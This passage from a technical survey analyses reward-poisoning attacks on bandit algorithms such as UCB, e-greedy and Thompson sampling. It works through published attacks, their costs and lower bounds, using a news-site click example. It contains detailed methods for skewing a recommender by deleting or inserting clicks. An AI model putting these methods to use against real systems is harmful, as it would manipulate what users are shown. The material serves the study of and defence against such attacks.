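Rangi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much poisoning an attack on UCB requires. The proof relies on UCB continuing to try every arm, even if an attacker sets every reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for large enough t, UCB has chosen each arm at least log(t/2) times by round t. With three arms, this holds from about round 36,000. By round 100,000, UCB has shown each article at least 11 times.

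The version of UCB in the proof uses a bonus of √(8 log t/n), twice as large as Slivkins's. Suppose UCB has neglected one article, showing it fewer than log(t/2) times by round t. From round t/2 on, that article's bonus alone is more than √8, or about 2.83. No article's average can exceed 1, so any other article's score drops below 2 once UCB has shown it a little over 8 log t times. UCB would then choose the neglected article instead.

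For t = 100,000, the proof divides the rounds between 50,000 and 75,000 into equal blocks of about 2,300 rounds. The number of blocks is about the maximum number of times the neglected article is assumed to be shown, so there must be at least one block in which it is never shown. But the other two articles can fill only about 182 rounds of that block before their scores fall too low for UCB to keep choosing them. UCB therefore can't have neglected the article.

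From this, Rangi and colleagues derive the minimum total change to the rewards that a successful attack needs. If the attacker changes article 1's rewards by a total of c, and the learner has shown the article n times, its average moves by at most c/n. Since n is at least log(t/2), a total that grows more slowly than log T shifts the average by less than UCB's bonus. The bonus therefore makes up for the attack, and the learner keeps returning to article 1 until it has enough data to identify it as the best.

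Success here means only that regret grows in proportion to T, which makes the lower bound stronger, because an attacker who can't cause linear regret also can't get a worse arm chosen in nearly every round. The theorem covers totals of up to (log T)^(1−ε) for a fixed ε above 0. Rangi and colleagues describe this as anything that grows more slowly than log T, which is slightly too broad, since (log T)/(log log T) also grows more slowly but eventually exceeds that limit.

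The bound depends on rewards having a limited range. Without that limit, an attacker can succeed by changing rewards by a total of order √(log T). In the simplest attack that Zuo describes, the attacker knows T and lowers a single reward for each non-target arm until the arm's average is more than 3σ√(log T) below the target's. UCB will then very probably never return to that arm. For 100,000 rounds and σ = 1/2, this gap is about 5.1, which is impossible on a site where rewards can only be 0 or 1.

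The lower bound applies to every attacker, including one who knows all the expected rewards exactly. Overwriting achieves a total of order log T without this knowledge. Against UCB with rewards between 0 and 1, exact knowledge can therefore reduce the total by at most a constant factor.

### Overwriting only the arms above the target

An attacker who knows the ordering can overwrite rewards only for the arms that rank above the target. Rangi and colleagues don't describe this variant, but it follows from the same reasoning as Proposition 1.

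The attack sets the expected reward of the higher-ranked arms to 0 and no longer changes the rewards of the lower-ranked arms, so the target becomes the best arm. UCB chooses each higher-ranked arm at most 8 (log T)/μ_target² times, as before, and each lower-ranked arm j at most 8 (log T)/(μ_target − μⱼ)² times.

On the three-article site, this saves at most about 77 deleted clicks on article 3. The saving is larger when many arms rank below the target. With twenty articles, one at 0.9, the target at 0.6 and eighteen at 0.3, overwriting every article except the target takes up to about 1,610 deleted clicks, while overwriting only the top article takes up to about 230.

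With this attack, fewer readers see the target article. The eighteen poor articles now trail it by 0.3 instead of 0.6, so the learner takes longer to drop them. Together they may get about 18,400 of the 100,000 visitors, compared with 4,600 if the attacker overwrites their rewards too.

This gets worse if an arm is only just below the target. If article 3 had a click rate of 0.58, the UCB bound would allow it more than 100,000 showings, and it could share the site with article 2 for the whole period. An attacker who knows only the ordering can tell that article 3 is below the target, but not by how much. One who knows the exact rates would notice the problem and lower article 3's rewards as well.

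A single ranking error can also defeat the variant. If the attacker mistakenly believes that article 1 is worse than article 2, he leaves article 1's rewards alone. Article 1 still appears to have a rate of 0.9, so the learner settles on it and shows article 2 at most about 1,023 times, no matter how many other arms he overwrites. This agrees with Liu and Shroff's result that a constant attack must subtract more than the gap from every arm better than the target. Here the attacker subtracts 0 from article 1, which has a gap of 0.3.

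The opposite error does the attacker little harm. If he wrongly places article 3 above the target, he deletes up to 77 clicks he could have left alone. He should therefore overwrite any arm he isn't sure about, and if he isn't sure about any of them, he has to go back to overwriting everything.

### What exact expected rewards save

The table compares the attacks on article 1, with a true rate of 0.9 and a target at 0.6, over 100,000 rounds. The totals are upper bounds calculated from the textbook UCB bound, not taken from the papers.

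| Attack | What the attacker knows | Average change per showing | Most showings of article 1 | Total change at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, margin 0.1 | Exact expected rewards | 0.4 | 9,210 | 3,684 |
| Oracle, margin 0.3 | Exact expected rewards | 0.6 | 1,023 | 614 |
| Replay from an arm at 0.3 | One arm below the target | 0.66 | 1,023 | 675 |
| Overwriting with 0 | Reward floor | 0.9 | 256 | 230 |

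The attacker who overwrites article 1's rewards with 0 knows the least and has the lowest total. Overwriting has the same average effect on article 1 as an oracle attack with a margin of 0.6, the largest the floor allows. Against UCB, a larger margin means a lower total, so even an attacker with exact knowledge should overwrite if they want the lowest total.

This result still holds if the attacker also overwrites article 3's rewards, which brings the total to about 307, half of what the oracle attack needs with a margin of 0.3. To save those 77 clicks, an attacker has to know that article 3 ranks below the target, but not its click rate. Jun and colleagues, Liu and Lai, and Rangi and colleagues don't state this contrast between exact values and ordering as a theorem.

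The true totals are probably lower than all of these bounds. The textbook bound allows for the chance that a bad arm's average is too high, but under overwriting, article 1's average is made up entirely of zeros and has no random error. UCB can then show article 1 only while a single bonus is at least 0.6, which limits it to about 64 showings and 58 deleted clicks. In the other attacks, article 1's average does vary, so this stricter limit describes a typical run but isn't guaranteed.

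Larger cuts don't make ε-greedy's random showings any rarer, so knowing the exact expected rewards does reduce the number of clicks an attacker deletes. With the same exploration rate as before (c = 10), overwriting deletes about 138 clicks in 100,000 rounds, and the oracle attack with a margin of 0.1 deletes about 46.

Against UCB, knowing the values lets the attacker make smaller changes. An article with a usual click rate of 0.9 that suddenly gets no clicks in 64 showings is easy to notice. With exact values, the attacker can make its rate appear to be 0.5, but has to keep this up over many more showings. Rangi and colleagues concede that overwriting may pull the rewards down "too much", and they prove that a gentler attack, which subtracts twice an estimate of each arm's gap, also works. The number of altered rounds then depends on the smallest gap between the target and any other arm,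 rather than on the target's height above the floor. On the news site, that gap is 0.3 and the height is 0.6, so for UCB the bound on altered rounds is about four times as high as with overwriting.

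## Attacks that estimate the expected rewards as they go

An attacker who starts out knowing nothing about the expected rewards can estimate them during the attack. A strong attacker can average each arm's unaltered rewards, while the learner's averages include the alterations. The two averages match only for the target arm, whose rewards the attacker leaves alone.

But a successful attack makes the learner avoid those other arms, so the attacker sees few rewards from them. His averages for these arms stay imprecise, and he has to allow for the error.

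### How far to trust an average

Jun and colleagues allow for an error of

β(N) = √((2σ²/N) log(π²KN²/(3δ))),

where N is the number of rewards in the average. Liu and Lai's attacker uses the same margin to look for the worst arm, and δ is again the probability of error that the attacker accepts.

| Setting (δ = 0.05) | N = 1 | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, σ = 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.053 | 0.007 |
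| News site, three articles, σ = 0.5 | 1.63 | 0.27 | 0.034 |

The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which says that the average of N rewards misses the expected reward by η or more with probability at most 2 exp(−Nη²/(2σ²)). Setting η to β(N) makes this bound 6δ/(π²KN²). Because the sum of 1/N² over all N is π²/6, adding these bounds over all K arms and all N gives δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every true average stays within β(N) of its expected reward for the whole attack.

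### Keeping an arm below the target under ε-greedy

Against ε-greedy, the attacker can't prevent random trials. He can make sure that the learner picks the target in every other round, by keeping the target's recorded average the highest. Whenever the learner pulls another arm i, Jun and colleagues' attacker enforces the condition

recorded average of arm i ≤ average of the target − 2β(N_target),

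where N_target is the number of times the learner has pulled the target. Let S be the sum of arm i's earlier recorded rewards, r its new true reward and n its number of pulls, including this one. The attacker subtracts

max(S + r − n × (average of the target − 2β(N_target)), 0).

The attacker needs the 2β term because the target arm's average can fall later, when the learner isn't pulling arm i and the attacker can't lower arm i's average further. The target arm's average is at most β(N_target) above its expected reward now and at most β(N_target) below it later, so it can fall by at most 2β(N_target).

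The next table shows a worked example, with invented rewards, of three pulls of an arm whose expected reward is 1. The target's expected reward is 0, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Pull of arm 1 | Pulls of the target so far | Target's average | Highest average allowed for arm 1 | True reward | Amount subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.05 | −0.57 | 1.02 | 1.59 |
| Second | 100 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
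| Third | 10,000 | 0.00 | −0.01 | 1.03 | 0.88 |

The attacker subtracts far too much at first because he has seen only one reward from the target. The excess stays in arm 1's recorded average and reduces the next change. After three pulls he has subtracted 3.06 in total, just over three times the gap. The oracle attack subtracts a fixed amount every time, regardless of earlier changes.

The formula doesn't limit the size of a change. If the attack begins after the learner has pulled arm 1 ten thousand times, the attacker must subtract about 10,000 from the next reward to bring the average down at once.

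Jun and colleagues bound the total change to arm i's rewards over N pulls by

N × (gap + β(N) + 3β(N_target)).

One β(N_target) covers the error in the target's average and the other two come from the enforced condition. The learner pulls arm i only in random trials, E times on average, where E is the sum of the exploration rates divided by K. Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, no other arm gets more than E + √(3E log(K/δ)) pulls. With an exploration rate of cK/t, the total change then grows like

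(sum of the gaps) × log T + σK√(log T),

apart from factors of order log log T. In the long run, starting without knowledge of the expected rewards therefore adds only a term that grows more slowly than what the oracle attack would spend anyway.

The theorem requires the exploration rates to add up to at least (K/(e − 2)) log(K/δ). In Jun and colleagues' simulation, with two arms, a rate of 1/t and δ = 0.025, the sum takes about 112,000 rounds to reach this threshold, more than the 100,000 they ran. They note that a slightly looser bound removes the requirement.

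Over 1,000 trials, the average total change grew in proportion to log t, and faster for larger gaps. When the gap and the noise level were both 0.1, ε-greedy pulled the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it.

### An extra margin against UCB

UCB returns to a neglected arm because that arm's bonus grows while the learner isn't pulling it. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the bonus after n pulls is 3σ√(log t/n), which is close to Slivkins's bonus when the rewards are clicks. The attacker lets the learner try each arm once without interference. After that, whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker pushes that arm's recorded average below the target's by 2β(N_target) plus a fixed margin Δ₀.

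UCB can pull that arm again only while its bonus exceeds Δ₀, which limits n to about (9σ²/Δ₀²) log t. Theorem 2 makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target gets all but

(K − 1)(2 + (9σ²/Δ₀²) log T)

of the rounds. If Δ₀ is about σ, the total change grows like log T times the sum of the gaps plus σK. As in the oracle attack, an attacker who knows T can reduce this to about Kσ√(log T), here by setting Δ₀ to about σ√(log T). The part that depends on the gaps no longer grows with T at all.

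A large early change can keep UCB away from an arm for a long time, after which UCB pulls it many times in a row. Suppose the same two arms have expected rewards of 1 and 0, σ and Δ₀ are both 0.1, and, for simplicity, every reward equals its expected value. In round 3, UCB pulls arm 1 for the second time, and the attacker subtracts 3.45 to bring its average to −0.72. UCB doesn't pull arm 1 again until about round 130,000. By then 2β(N_target) is almost zero, so the attacker keeps arm 1's average only about 0.1 below the target's. UCB pulls arm 1 roughly 90 times in a row before the arm's bonus is small enough for UCB to return to the target, and these pulls raise the total change to about 100. After a million rounds the total is about 130.

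With real noise, the run of pulls can start at widely different times. If the target's first reward is 0.1 instead of 0, the run starts at around round 8,000. A short simulation can therefore greatly underestimate the total amount by which the attacker must change the rewards.

When Jun and colleagues ran UCB for ten million rounds, the total change to the rewards also rose sharply near the start and then grew slowly. A larger Δ₀ reduced this total. In the run whose pulls they report, UCB chose the target in all but two rounds under attack, compared with only 156 rounds when there was no attack.

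### Attacking an unknown algorithm

Liu and Shroff wanted an attack that works without knowledge of the learner's algorithm. In their adaptive attack by constant estimation (ACE), the attacker subtracts his current upper estimate of the gap. When the learner pulls arm a, he subtracts

max(true average of a − average of the target + β(N_a) + β(N_target), 0).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this amount always exceeds the real gap. The attacker doesn't look at the learner's recorded averages or need a margin fitted to a particular bonus. In the two-arm problem, if each arm has been pulled a hundred times and the averages are accurate, he subtracts about 1.11 to cover a gap of 1.

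According to Theorem 4, ACE succeeds with probability at least 1 − 2δ against any learner whose regret is of order log T with probability at least 1 − δ. The total change is of order log T times the sum, over the other arms, of the gap plus 4β(1). In the two-arm problem, 4β(1) is 1.25, which is more than the gap. The term comes from treating every pull as the first, so it overstates the later changes.

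Liu and Shroff tested ACE on two arms with σ = 0.1 over 100,000 rounds, in 100 trials for various gaps. It made ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling choose the target almost all the time. Against ε-greedy, it needed slightly more total change than Jun and colleagues' attack. Against UCB, it needed much more, even though Jun and colleagues' attack used the margin they recommend when T is unknown.

### Does the proof cover changing rewards?

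Liu and Shroff's proof of Theorem 4 reuses the argument for constant cuts, which works only if each arm's altered rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. ACE violates this condition because the attacker's cut depends on all the rewards he has seen and shrinks as his estimates improve, so an arm's altered rewards drift upwards. A regret guarantee for fixed distributions doesn't cover this case, so a learner could satisfy it and still respond to the drift by exploring all the arms again.

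The argument also depends on a fixed distance between the target and the other arms, because it counts the pulls by dividing the regret by that distance. With ACE, the distance tends to zero as the error terms disappear. The attacker then subtracts almost exactly the gap, which is the borderline case where a constant attack fails.

A rough calculation gives the number of times UCB pulls a non-target arm under ACE. After n pulls, the arm's recorded average is below the target's by about the average of β(1), β(2) and so on up to β(n). Since β falls roughly like 1/√n, that average is about 2β(n), or 4σ√(log n/n) for large n. UCB's bonus is 3σ√(log t/n). Both contain the factor σ/√n, so UCB keeps pulling the arm as long as 3√(log t) is greater than 4√(log n), or until n reaches about t^(9/16).

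By this estimate, ACE succeeds against UCB, because T^(9/16) is a share of T that shrinks toward zero as T grows. But the total change grows much faster than the logarithmic rate in the theorem. Going from 100,000 rounds to a million would multiply the number of pulls by about 3.7, whereas logarithmic growth would add only 20%. Liu and Shroff describe the total change in their simulations as consistent with log T, so a run well beyond 100,000 rounds would be a useful check.

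An attacker can avoid the shrinking distance by adding a fixed margin ξ to each cut, as in the oracle attack. UCB then pulls each of the other arms at most about (9σ²/ξ²) log T times. This doesn't extend the result to every learner, since the rewards still change over time. Learners designed for changing rewards, like those in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, do have guarantees in this setting. Replaying rewards from a worse arm avoids both problems, because they all come from one fixed distribution.

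### Increasing the margin with every pull

Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could also keep the total change to UCB's rewards near √(log T). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020), a revised version of the paper on UCB, shows that such an attacker can. The attacker replaces the fixed margin Δ₀ with 3σ exp(n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled the arm.

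UCB's bonus is at most 3σ√(log T), and the margin reaches that size when n is ½ log log T, so no other arm gets more than ½ log log T pulls, rounded up. That limit is two pulls in a million rounds and three in 10^100 rounds. Zuo's earlier version multiplied the margin by 1.1 with each pull instead of by e, which allowed up to 14 pulls in a million rounds.

The total change is of order Kσ√(log T) plus the sum of the gaps, ignoring log log T factors. Zuo gives a similar attack on Thompson sampling with normally distributed beliefs, where the margin again grows exponentially.

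Zuo compared the attacks in simulations with two arms over a million rounds. The table shows the total change to the rewards in three of the nine settings.

| Noise level σ | Gap | Jun and colleagues against UCB | Zuo against UCB | Zuo against Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 129.4 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

The 129.4 is close to the 130 calculated above for a margin of σ. Zuo's attacker avoids the late run of pulls by never relaxing the margin. In these attacks, the learner pulled the other arm at most twice in any trial. Noise matters less against Thompson sampling because the posterior distributions in this version have a spread of 1/√n whatever the value of σ.

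The revised paper also quantifies Zuo's lower bounds for UCB and ε-greedy and adds one for Thompson sampling. These bounds hold for two arms with normally distributed rewards once T is large enough, even if the attacker knows T.

- Against UCB, an attacker who spends less than gap + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1 leaves the better arm more than T/26 pulls, with probability 0.9.
- Against Thompson sampling, the limit is gap + 0.1√(log T). Below it, the better arm gets more than T/10 pulls with probability 0.81.
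- Against ε-greedy with a rate of 2c/t, the limit is (c × gap × log T)/6, and the better arm then gets more than T/4 pulls with probability 0.8.

For UCB and Thompson sampling, these bounds grow at the same rate as the total change in Zuo's attacks, apart from log log T factors, but they are much smaller. With σ = 1, a gap of 1 and a million rounds, the formula for UCB gives about 0.8, while the attack made a total change of 15.9. An attack with the same growth could therefore still need considerably less total change.

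### Why √(log T) and log T can both be right

Zuo's attack can stay below the log T bound for rewards between 0 and 1 because its changes can be of any size.

Zuo's explanation of the lower bound shows why this matters. Suppose UCB pulls a better arm n times and then leaves it alone until round T. Its average must be below the target's by at least its bonus, so the attacker has to change its rewards by a total of about

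n × (gap + 3σ√(log T/n)) = n × gap + 3σ√(n log T).

Both terms grow with n, so the total is smallest when the attack misleads the learner after a single pull. For article 1 on the news site, with a gap of 0.3, σ = 0.5 and 100,000 visitors, the total for n = 1 is about 5.4. The attacker would have to record one visitor's click as about −4.5 clicks.

The site accepts no reward below 0, so article 1's average can't be more than 0.6 below the target's. The bonus falls to 0.6 only after about 72 showings. For n = 72 the formula gives a total change of about 65, so the attacker has to delete every click in those showings. The required n is proportional to log T, so the total change is too. If rewards had no limit, a single change of 5.4 would have the same effect as deleting those 65 clicks.

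### Making the formulas work for clicks

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, explain why Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB doesn't work as written when every reward is 0 or 1. (This is Jinhang Zuo, while the Zuo of the previous sections is Shiliang Zuo.)

The formula may give a reduction of 0.4 for a click, but the attacker can only delete the click or leave it. Deleting every such click may remove more reward than necessary, while the learner may return to the wrong arm if he leaves them all. The reduction may also be more than 1, or may be required when the visitor didn't click and there is nothing to delete. On the news site with Δ₀ = 0.1, the highest average allowed for article 1 is likely to be negative until the site has shown article 2 about 120 times.

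In the repaired attack, the attacker sets a ceiling on the recorded click rate of each article other than the target. The ceiling is the target's average minus 2β(N_target) minus Δ₀, or 0 if that is negative. When a visitor clicks on one of these articles, the attacker deletes the click if keeping it would push the article's recorded rate above the ceiling.

The ceiling can fall when the target's average falls. Suppose article 1 has three recorded clicks in ten showings and a ceiling of 0.3, which then drops to 0.2. If the next visitor clicks, the original formula requires the attacker to remove 1.8 clicks from a single record. Instead, he keeps using the last ceiling he could enforce until he can enforce the newer one. Zuo and colleagues call this conservative estimation. The old ceiling is always enforceable, because deleting the new click leaves the number of clicks the same while the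 number of showings rises by one.

Rounding adds at most one deleted click per article over the whole attack. If the attacker deletes a whole click when the formula gives 0.4, the extra 0.6 counts towards the next change.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the target gets all but (K − 1)(1 + (3/Δ₀²) log T) rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ, and that the number of deleted clicks is eventually of order log T. The theorem holds only if Δ₀ is smaller than the target's click rate, a condition they don't state. Suppose there are two articles, the target has a click rate of 0.03 and Δ₀ is 0.1. The theorem's bound on showings of the other article is about 4,150 in a million rounds. But even if the attacker deletes all the other article's clicks, its observed click rate is only 0.03 below the target's, and UCB shows it roughly 24,500 times. The attack still succeeds, but more slowly than the bound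 implies.

For targets with such low click rates, the attack hardly differs from overwriting every reward with 0. With three articles and Δ₀ = 0.01, the ceiling typically stays at 0 until the site has shown the target about 145,000 times. Until then the attacker deletes every click on the other articles, as he would without any estimates.

Zuo and colleagues ran a test with two arms over 10,000 rounds, in which the better arm had a click rate of 0.85 and the target arm had rates from 0.03 to 0.15. They compared their repaired attack with a simple adaptation of Jun and colleagues' formula, which deletes a click whenever the formula gives a positive value. Their attack deleted fewer clicks and got the target chosen more often.

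They also extended it to sites that show a list of several items. There, the attacker picks enough other items at random to fill the list alongside the target, and leaves the clicks on all of them alone. If he suppressed everything except the target, he would have to delete clicks forever, because the site has to fill the other places. In simulations where users look at each position with a known probability, the attack was compared with deleting every click outside the chosen list. It deleted 50% fewer clicks on synthetic data and 40% fewer on MovieLens film data, and the target appeared about equally often under both methods.

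If the attacker doesn't know the algorithm, Zuo and colleagues have him delete clicks at random. He deletes each click on an item outside the chosen list with probability

(upper estimate of its click rate − lower estimate of the target's) / (upper estimate of its click rate),

where each estimate differs from the true average by β. With exact values, this would be one third for article 1, which brings its rate down from 0.9 to 0.6. With a thousand showings of each article and accurate averages, it is about one half. As the estimates improve, the probability approaches one third and article 1's apparent rate approaches the target's. The proof treats the altered problem as an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is better, so it has the same weakness as the proof for ACE.

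### What the attacker still has to know

All these attacks require the attacker to see the chosen arm and its true reward in every round, but they differ in what else they require.

| Attack | Does he need to know the algorithm? | Does he need to know T? | Works with clicks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun and colleagues, ε-greedy | Yes, but not the exploration rate | No | No |
| Jun and colleagues, UCB | Yes | Only to reach √(log T) | No |
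| ACE | No | No | No |
| Zuo | Yes | No | No |
| Zuo and colleagues, ceiling on click rates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zuo and colleagues, random deletion | No | No | Yes |

The attacker also needs the noise level σ, or at least an upper limit on it, to calculate β. If he assumes too little noise, β is too small. The target's average may then fall below another arm's recorded average, or ACE may subtract less than the gap. If he assumes too much, the attack still works, but he changes the rewards more than necessary. For an article with a click rate of 0.03, the standard deviation of a single click record is only about 0.17, so the usual σ = 0.5 is cautious and makes him delete extra clicks.

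## Attacks that do not see which arm was chosen

A weak attacker can't see which article the site will show, so he would have to overwrite the rewards of articles 1 and 3 with the floor, 0, for every visitor. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) counts a round as corrupted if the attacker changes any arm's reward, whether or not the learner picks that arm. By this count, overwriting blindly corrupts all T rounds, so it is not a successful attack.

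Their own attack, which they call observation-free, tampers only at the start:

1. For the first C₁ rounds, every arm returns 0.
2. For the next C₂ rounds, the target returns 1 and every other arm returns 0.
3. After that, the attacker does nothing.

The attack also returns 0 for the target so that all three articles look equally bad. The learner then keeps trying all of them and records many zeros for article 1. If only the other articles returned 0, the learner would soon switch to article 2 and record few zeros for article 1. In the second phase, the false clicks raise the target's average again.

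### Why the early damage lasts

Xu and colleagues attack a version of UCB with a bonus of √(log T/n). Suppose the site has 100,000 visitors and the target is again article 2, with a click rate of μ = 0.6.

In the first phase, every average is 0, so UCB picks the article it has shown least often, and the three articles take turns. The attacker sets C₁ to K(log T)/μ², which is about 96 rounds. By then, each article has been shown 32 times without a click, and its bonus has fallen to 0.6, the target's true click rate.

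The attacker sets C₂ to C₁ × μ/(1 − μ), or 144 rounds. UCB picks article 2 in all of them, and its average rises to about 0.82. (A third as many rounds would have brought it back to 0.6.)

Once the attack stops, article 2's average drifts down towards 0.6. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, its bonus keeps its score above 0.6 throughout, even when its average falls below that value. The scores of articles 1 and 3 remain at 0.6, because they change only when the site shows those articles. Article 1 would need about 64 real showings to bring its average back up to 0.6, but UCB never shows it again.

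The attacker has corrupted 240 rounds, and only 64 visitors have seen an article other than the target. Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, both numbers are of order K(log T)/μ². This expression leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − μ) in the number of corrupted rounds, which matters only if the target's click rate is close to 1.

A strong attacker who overwrites rewards with 0 needs fewer changes than the observation-free attack. Against the same version of UCB, the strong attacker alters the records of about 64 showings and deletes about 38 clicks, while the observation-free attack deletes about 58 real clicks and adds about 58 false ones.

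Thompson sampling also shows the articles about equally often in the first phase, because an article with fewer failures tends to get higher draws. After 32 showings without a click, an article's draw exceeds 0.3 only about once in 130,000 rounds, while the target's draws settle around 0.6. The bound is again of order K(log T)/μ².

The attack has to last longer against ε-greedy because the learner's random trials never stop adding real rewards to article 1's average. If ε is constant and random trials take up T^(2/3) rounds, the site shows article 1 at random about 718 times in 100,000 rounds. The attacker then needs about 360 zeros to keep article 1's average below 0.6 until the end. This requires a first phase of roughly 1,080 rounds and a second of 540, plus a margin for chance.

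The proof for ε-greedy uses a far more cautious formula, C₁ = Tε(log T)(4/μ − 2), which gives about 116,000 rounds here, more than the number of visitors to the site. The proof also assumes that ε-greedy breaks ties at random. If the algorithm always chose article 3 when averages were equal, article 1 would collect zeros only in random trials.

### Mean-based algorithms

Xu and colleagues call an algorithm mean-based if it meets three conditions:

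- Its choice probabilities depend only on each arm's average recorded reward and number of pulls.
- Raising an arm's average never makes the algorithm less likely to pick it.
- If an arm's average is below the highest, more pulls with the same average never make the algorithm more likely to pick it.

They count UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling as mean-based. Their Theorem 1 states that for any mean-based algorithm with sublinear regret in normal use, there is some bandit problem in which an attacker can cause linear regret by corrupting a vanishing share of the rounds. The proof compares three problems with two arms each:

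- In problem A, arm 1 is the better arm, arm 2 is the target with expected reward μ, and the attacker carries out the full attack.
- In problem B, arm 1 returns 0 and arm 2 returns 1, except that both return 0 for the first C₁ rounds.
- In problem C, there is no attack, and the arms always return μ/4 and μ/2.

Until the end of the second phase, the learner gets the same rewards in A and B. To have low regret in B, it must soon settle on arm 2, so it does the same in A. When the attack in A stops, arm 1 has a lower average and more pulls than in C, while arm 2's average very probably stays above μ/2. The learner seldom picks arm 1 in C, and by the definition of a mean-based algorithm it is no more likely to pick arm 1 in A. But arm 1 is the best arm in A, so regret grows in proportion to T. With expected rewards of 1 and ½, the proof gives an expected regret of at least T/16.

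The theorem proves only that such a problem exists, and linear regret is the weaker standard of success. The separate proofs for UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling show that the learner chooses the target arm in almost all rounds of any problem where that arm's expected reward isn't too small.

EXP3, a standard algorithm for rewards that follow no fixed distribution, is not mean-based. It divides each reward by the probability of choosing the arm that produced it, adds the result to that arm's total and favours arms with high totals. A rarely chosen arm therefore gets a large credit whenever it does well, and on average each total equals what the arm would have earned if the learner had chosen it every time.

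This makes the early damage temporary. The first phase of the attack on the news site gives no article an advantage, since they all earn nothing. The second phase puts article 2 ahead by 144 on average. Article 1 then gains 0.3 on it per round, so the lead is gone after about 480 more visitors. EXP3 is still vulnerable to a strong attacker, because the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* works against any learner with sublinear regret on such rewards.

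Xu (2021), in *Adversarial Attack and Robust Learning in Multi-Arm Bandit Problems*, finds that ε-greedy is robust if it calculates its averages only from random trials. With a constant ε, these trials are spread evenly over time, so an attack on 240 of 100,000 rounds affects about 0.24% of them. If ε instead fell like 1/t, a large share of the random trials would take place during the attack, and this protection would be much weaker.

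### Which expected rewards the attacker uses

Xu and colleagues assume the attacker knows the expected reward of every arm, but they note that the formulas for C₁ and C₂ contain only the target arm's. The attacker doesn't need to know the gaps between the arms or their ordering, because every non-target arm returns 0 during the attack, whatever its true rate. The attacker still needs to know the number of arms, the horizon and the learner's algorithm.

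An attacker who cannot see which arm was chosen has to decide in advance when he can stop, and can use μ to do so, unlike a strong attacker who overwrites rewards with the lowest possible value.

The attacker needs only a lower bound on μ. If the attacker on the news site knows only that article 2's click rate is at least 0.3, the formulas give about 550 corrupted rounds instead of 240, and the attack still works. If he wrongly believes that the rate is 0.9, he stops the first phase after about 14 showings of each article, when their bonuses are still 0.9. Once article 2's average has fallen far enough towards 0.6, UCB returns to article 1 and learns its true click rate.

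The attack takes up many rounds when the target has a low click rate. At a rate of 0.03, the formulas for UCB give almost 40,000 of the 100,000 rounds.

### Estimating the target's expected reward

Xu and colleagues also describe a version for an attacker who doesn't know μ. He starts the first phase without fixing its length and calculates a lower estimate,

average true reward of the target − √(log T/n),

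where n is the number of times the learner has picked the target. When the lower estimate reaches 2√(log T/n), he stops estimating. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the estimate then lies between μ/2 and μ. He uses it to calculate C₁ and C₂, and extends C₁ if more rounds than that have already passed. The number of corrupted rounds keeps the same order as before.

But n depends on the learner's choices, which the attacker isn't supposed to see. Xu's thesis uses n in the same way.

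This is easy to fix in the formal model, where every arm produces a reward in every round and the attacker sees all the rewards before he changes any. He therefore sees one reward from the target per round, whether or not the learner picks it, and can replace n with the number of rounds so far. For article 2, he would typically stop estimating after about 288 rounds, with an estimate of 0.4. The second phase takes another 192 rounds, for a total of 480, twice as many as when he knows μ.

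This repair doesn't work on a real news site, where a visitor can click on article 2 only if the site shows it. An attacker who sees that click also knows which article the site chose. An attacker who can't see the site's choices has to get a lower bound on μ another way, perhaps from how the same article did on another site.

### The simulation

Xu and colleagues tested the attack on two arms with expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 over 50,000 rounds. The target was the arm at 0.8.

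| Learner | First phase | Second phase | Share of rounds corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 34 | 66 | 0.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 34 | 66 | 0.2% |
| ε-greedy | 150 | 150 | 0.6% |

After the attack, UCB almost never pulled the better arm, Thompson sampling never did, and ε-greedy pulled it only in trials where it chose an arm at random. Without an attack, all three pulled it almost all the time.

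The phase lengths are tuned to this problem. With μ = 0.8, the target's true expected reward, K(log T)/μ² is 33.8, which matches the 34 rounds of the first phase. In the second phase, 66 false rewards of 1 bring the target's average back to almost exactly 0.8. An attacker who did not know the target's expected reward would have needed longer phases to be safe.

The 150 rounds for ε-greedy are also enough only if the exploration rate is low. They give the better arm about 75 zeros, which about 600 random trials of that arm would outweigh. If ε were above roughly 2.4%, the better arm would probably regain the lead within the 50,000 rounds.

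Further runs used a better arm with an expected reward of 1 and targets with expected rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The number of times the learner pulled the better arm grew in proportion to log T with UCB and Thompson sampling, as the theorems predict, and to T^(2/3) with ε-greedy. The growth rates were the same when the attacker had to estimate μ, but this version of the attack used the count of target pulls, so these runs didn't test a blind attacker.

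### What an attacker gains by watching the learner

An attacker who knows the algorithm and sees all the rewards can calculate which arm a deterministic learner such as UCB will choose next, so seeing the choice gives him no new information. Seeing it does matter when the learner chooses at random.

*Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* argues that strong attackers are more realistic, because a malicious user of a recommender sees the recommendation before giving false feedback. That is true of a single user, but that user controls only his own feedback. The observation-free attack requires control over every early visitor's record, which is more like access to the site's logging system.

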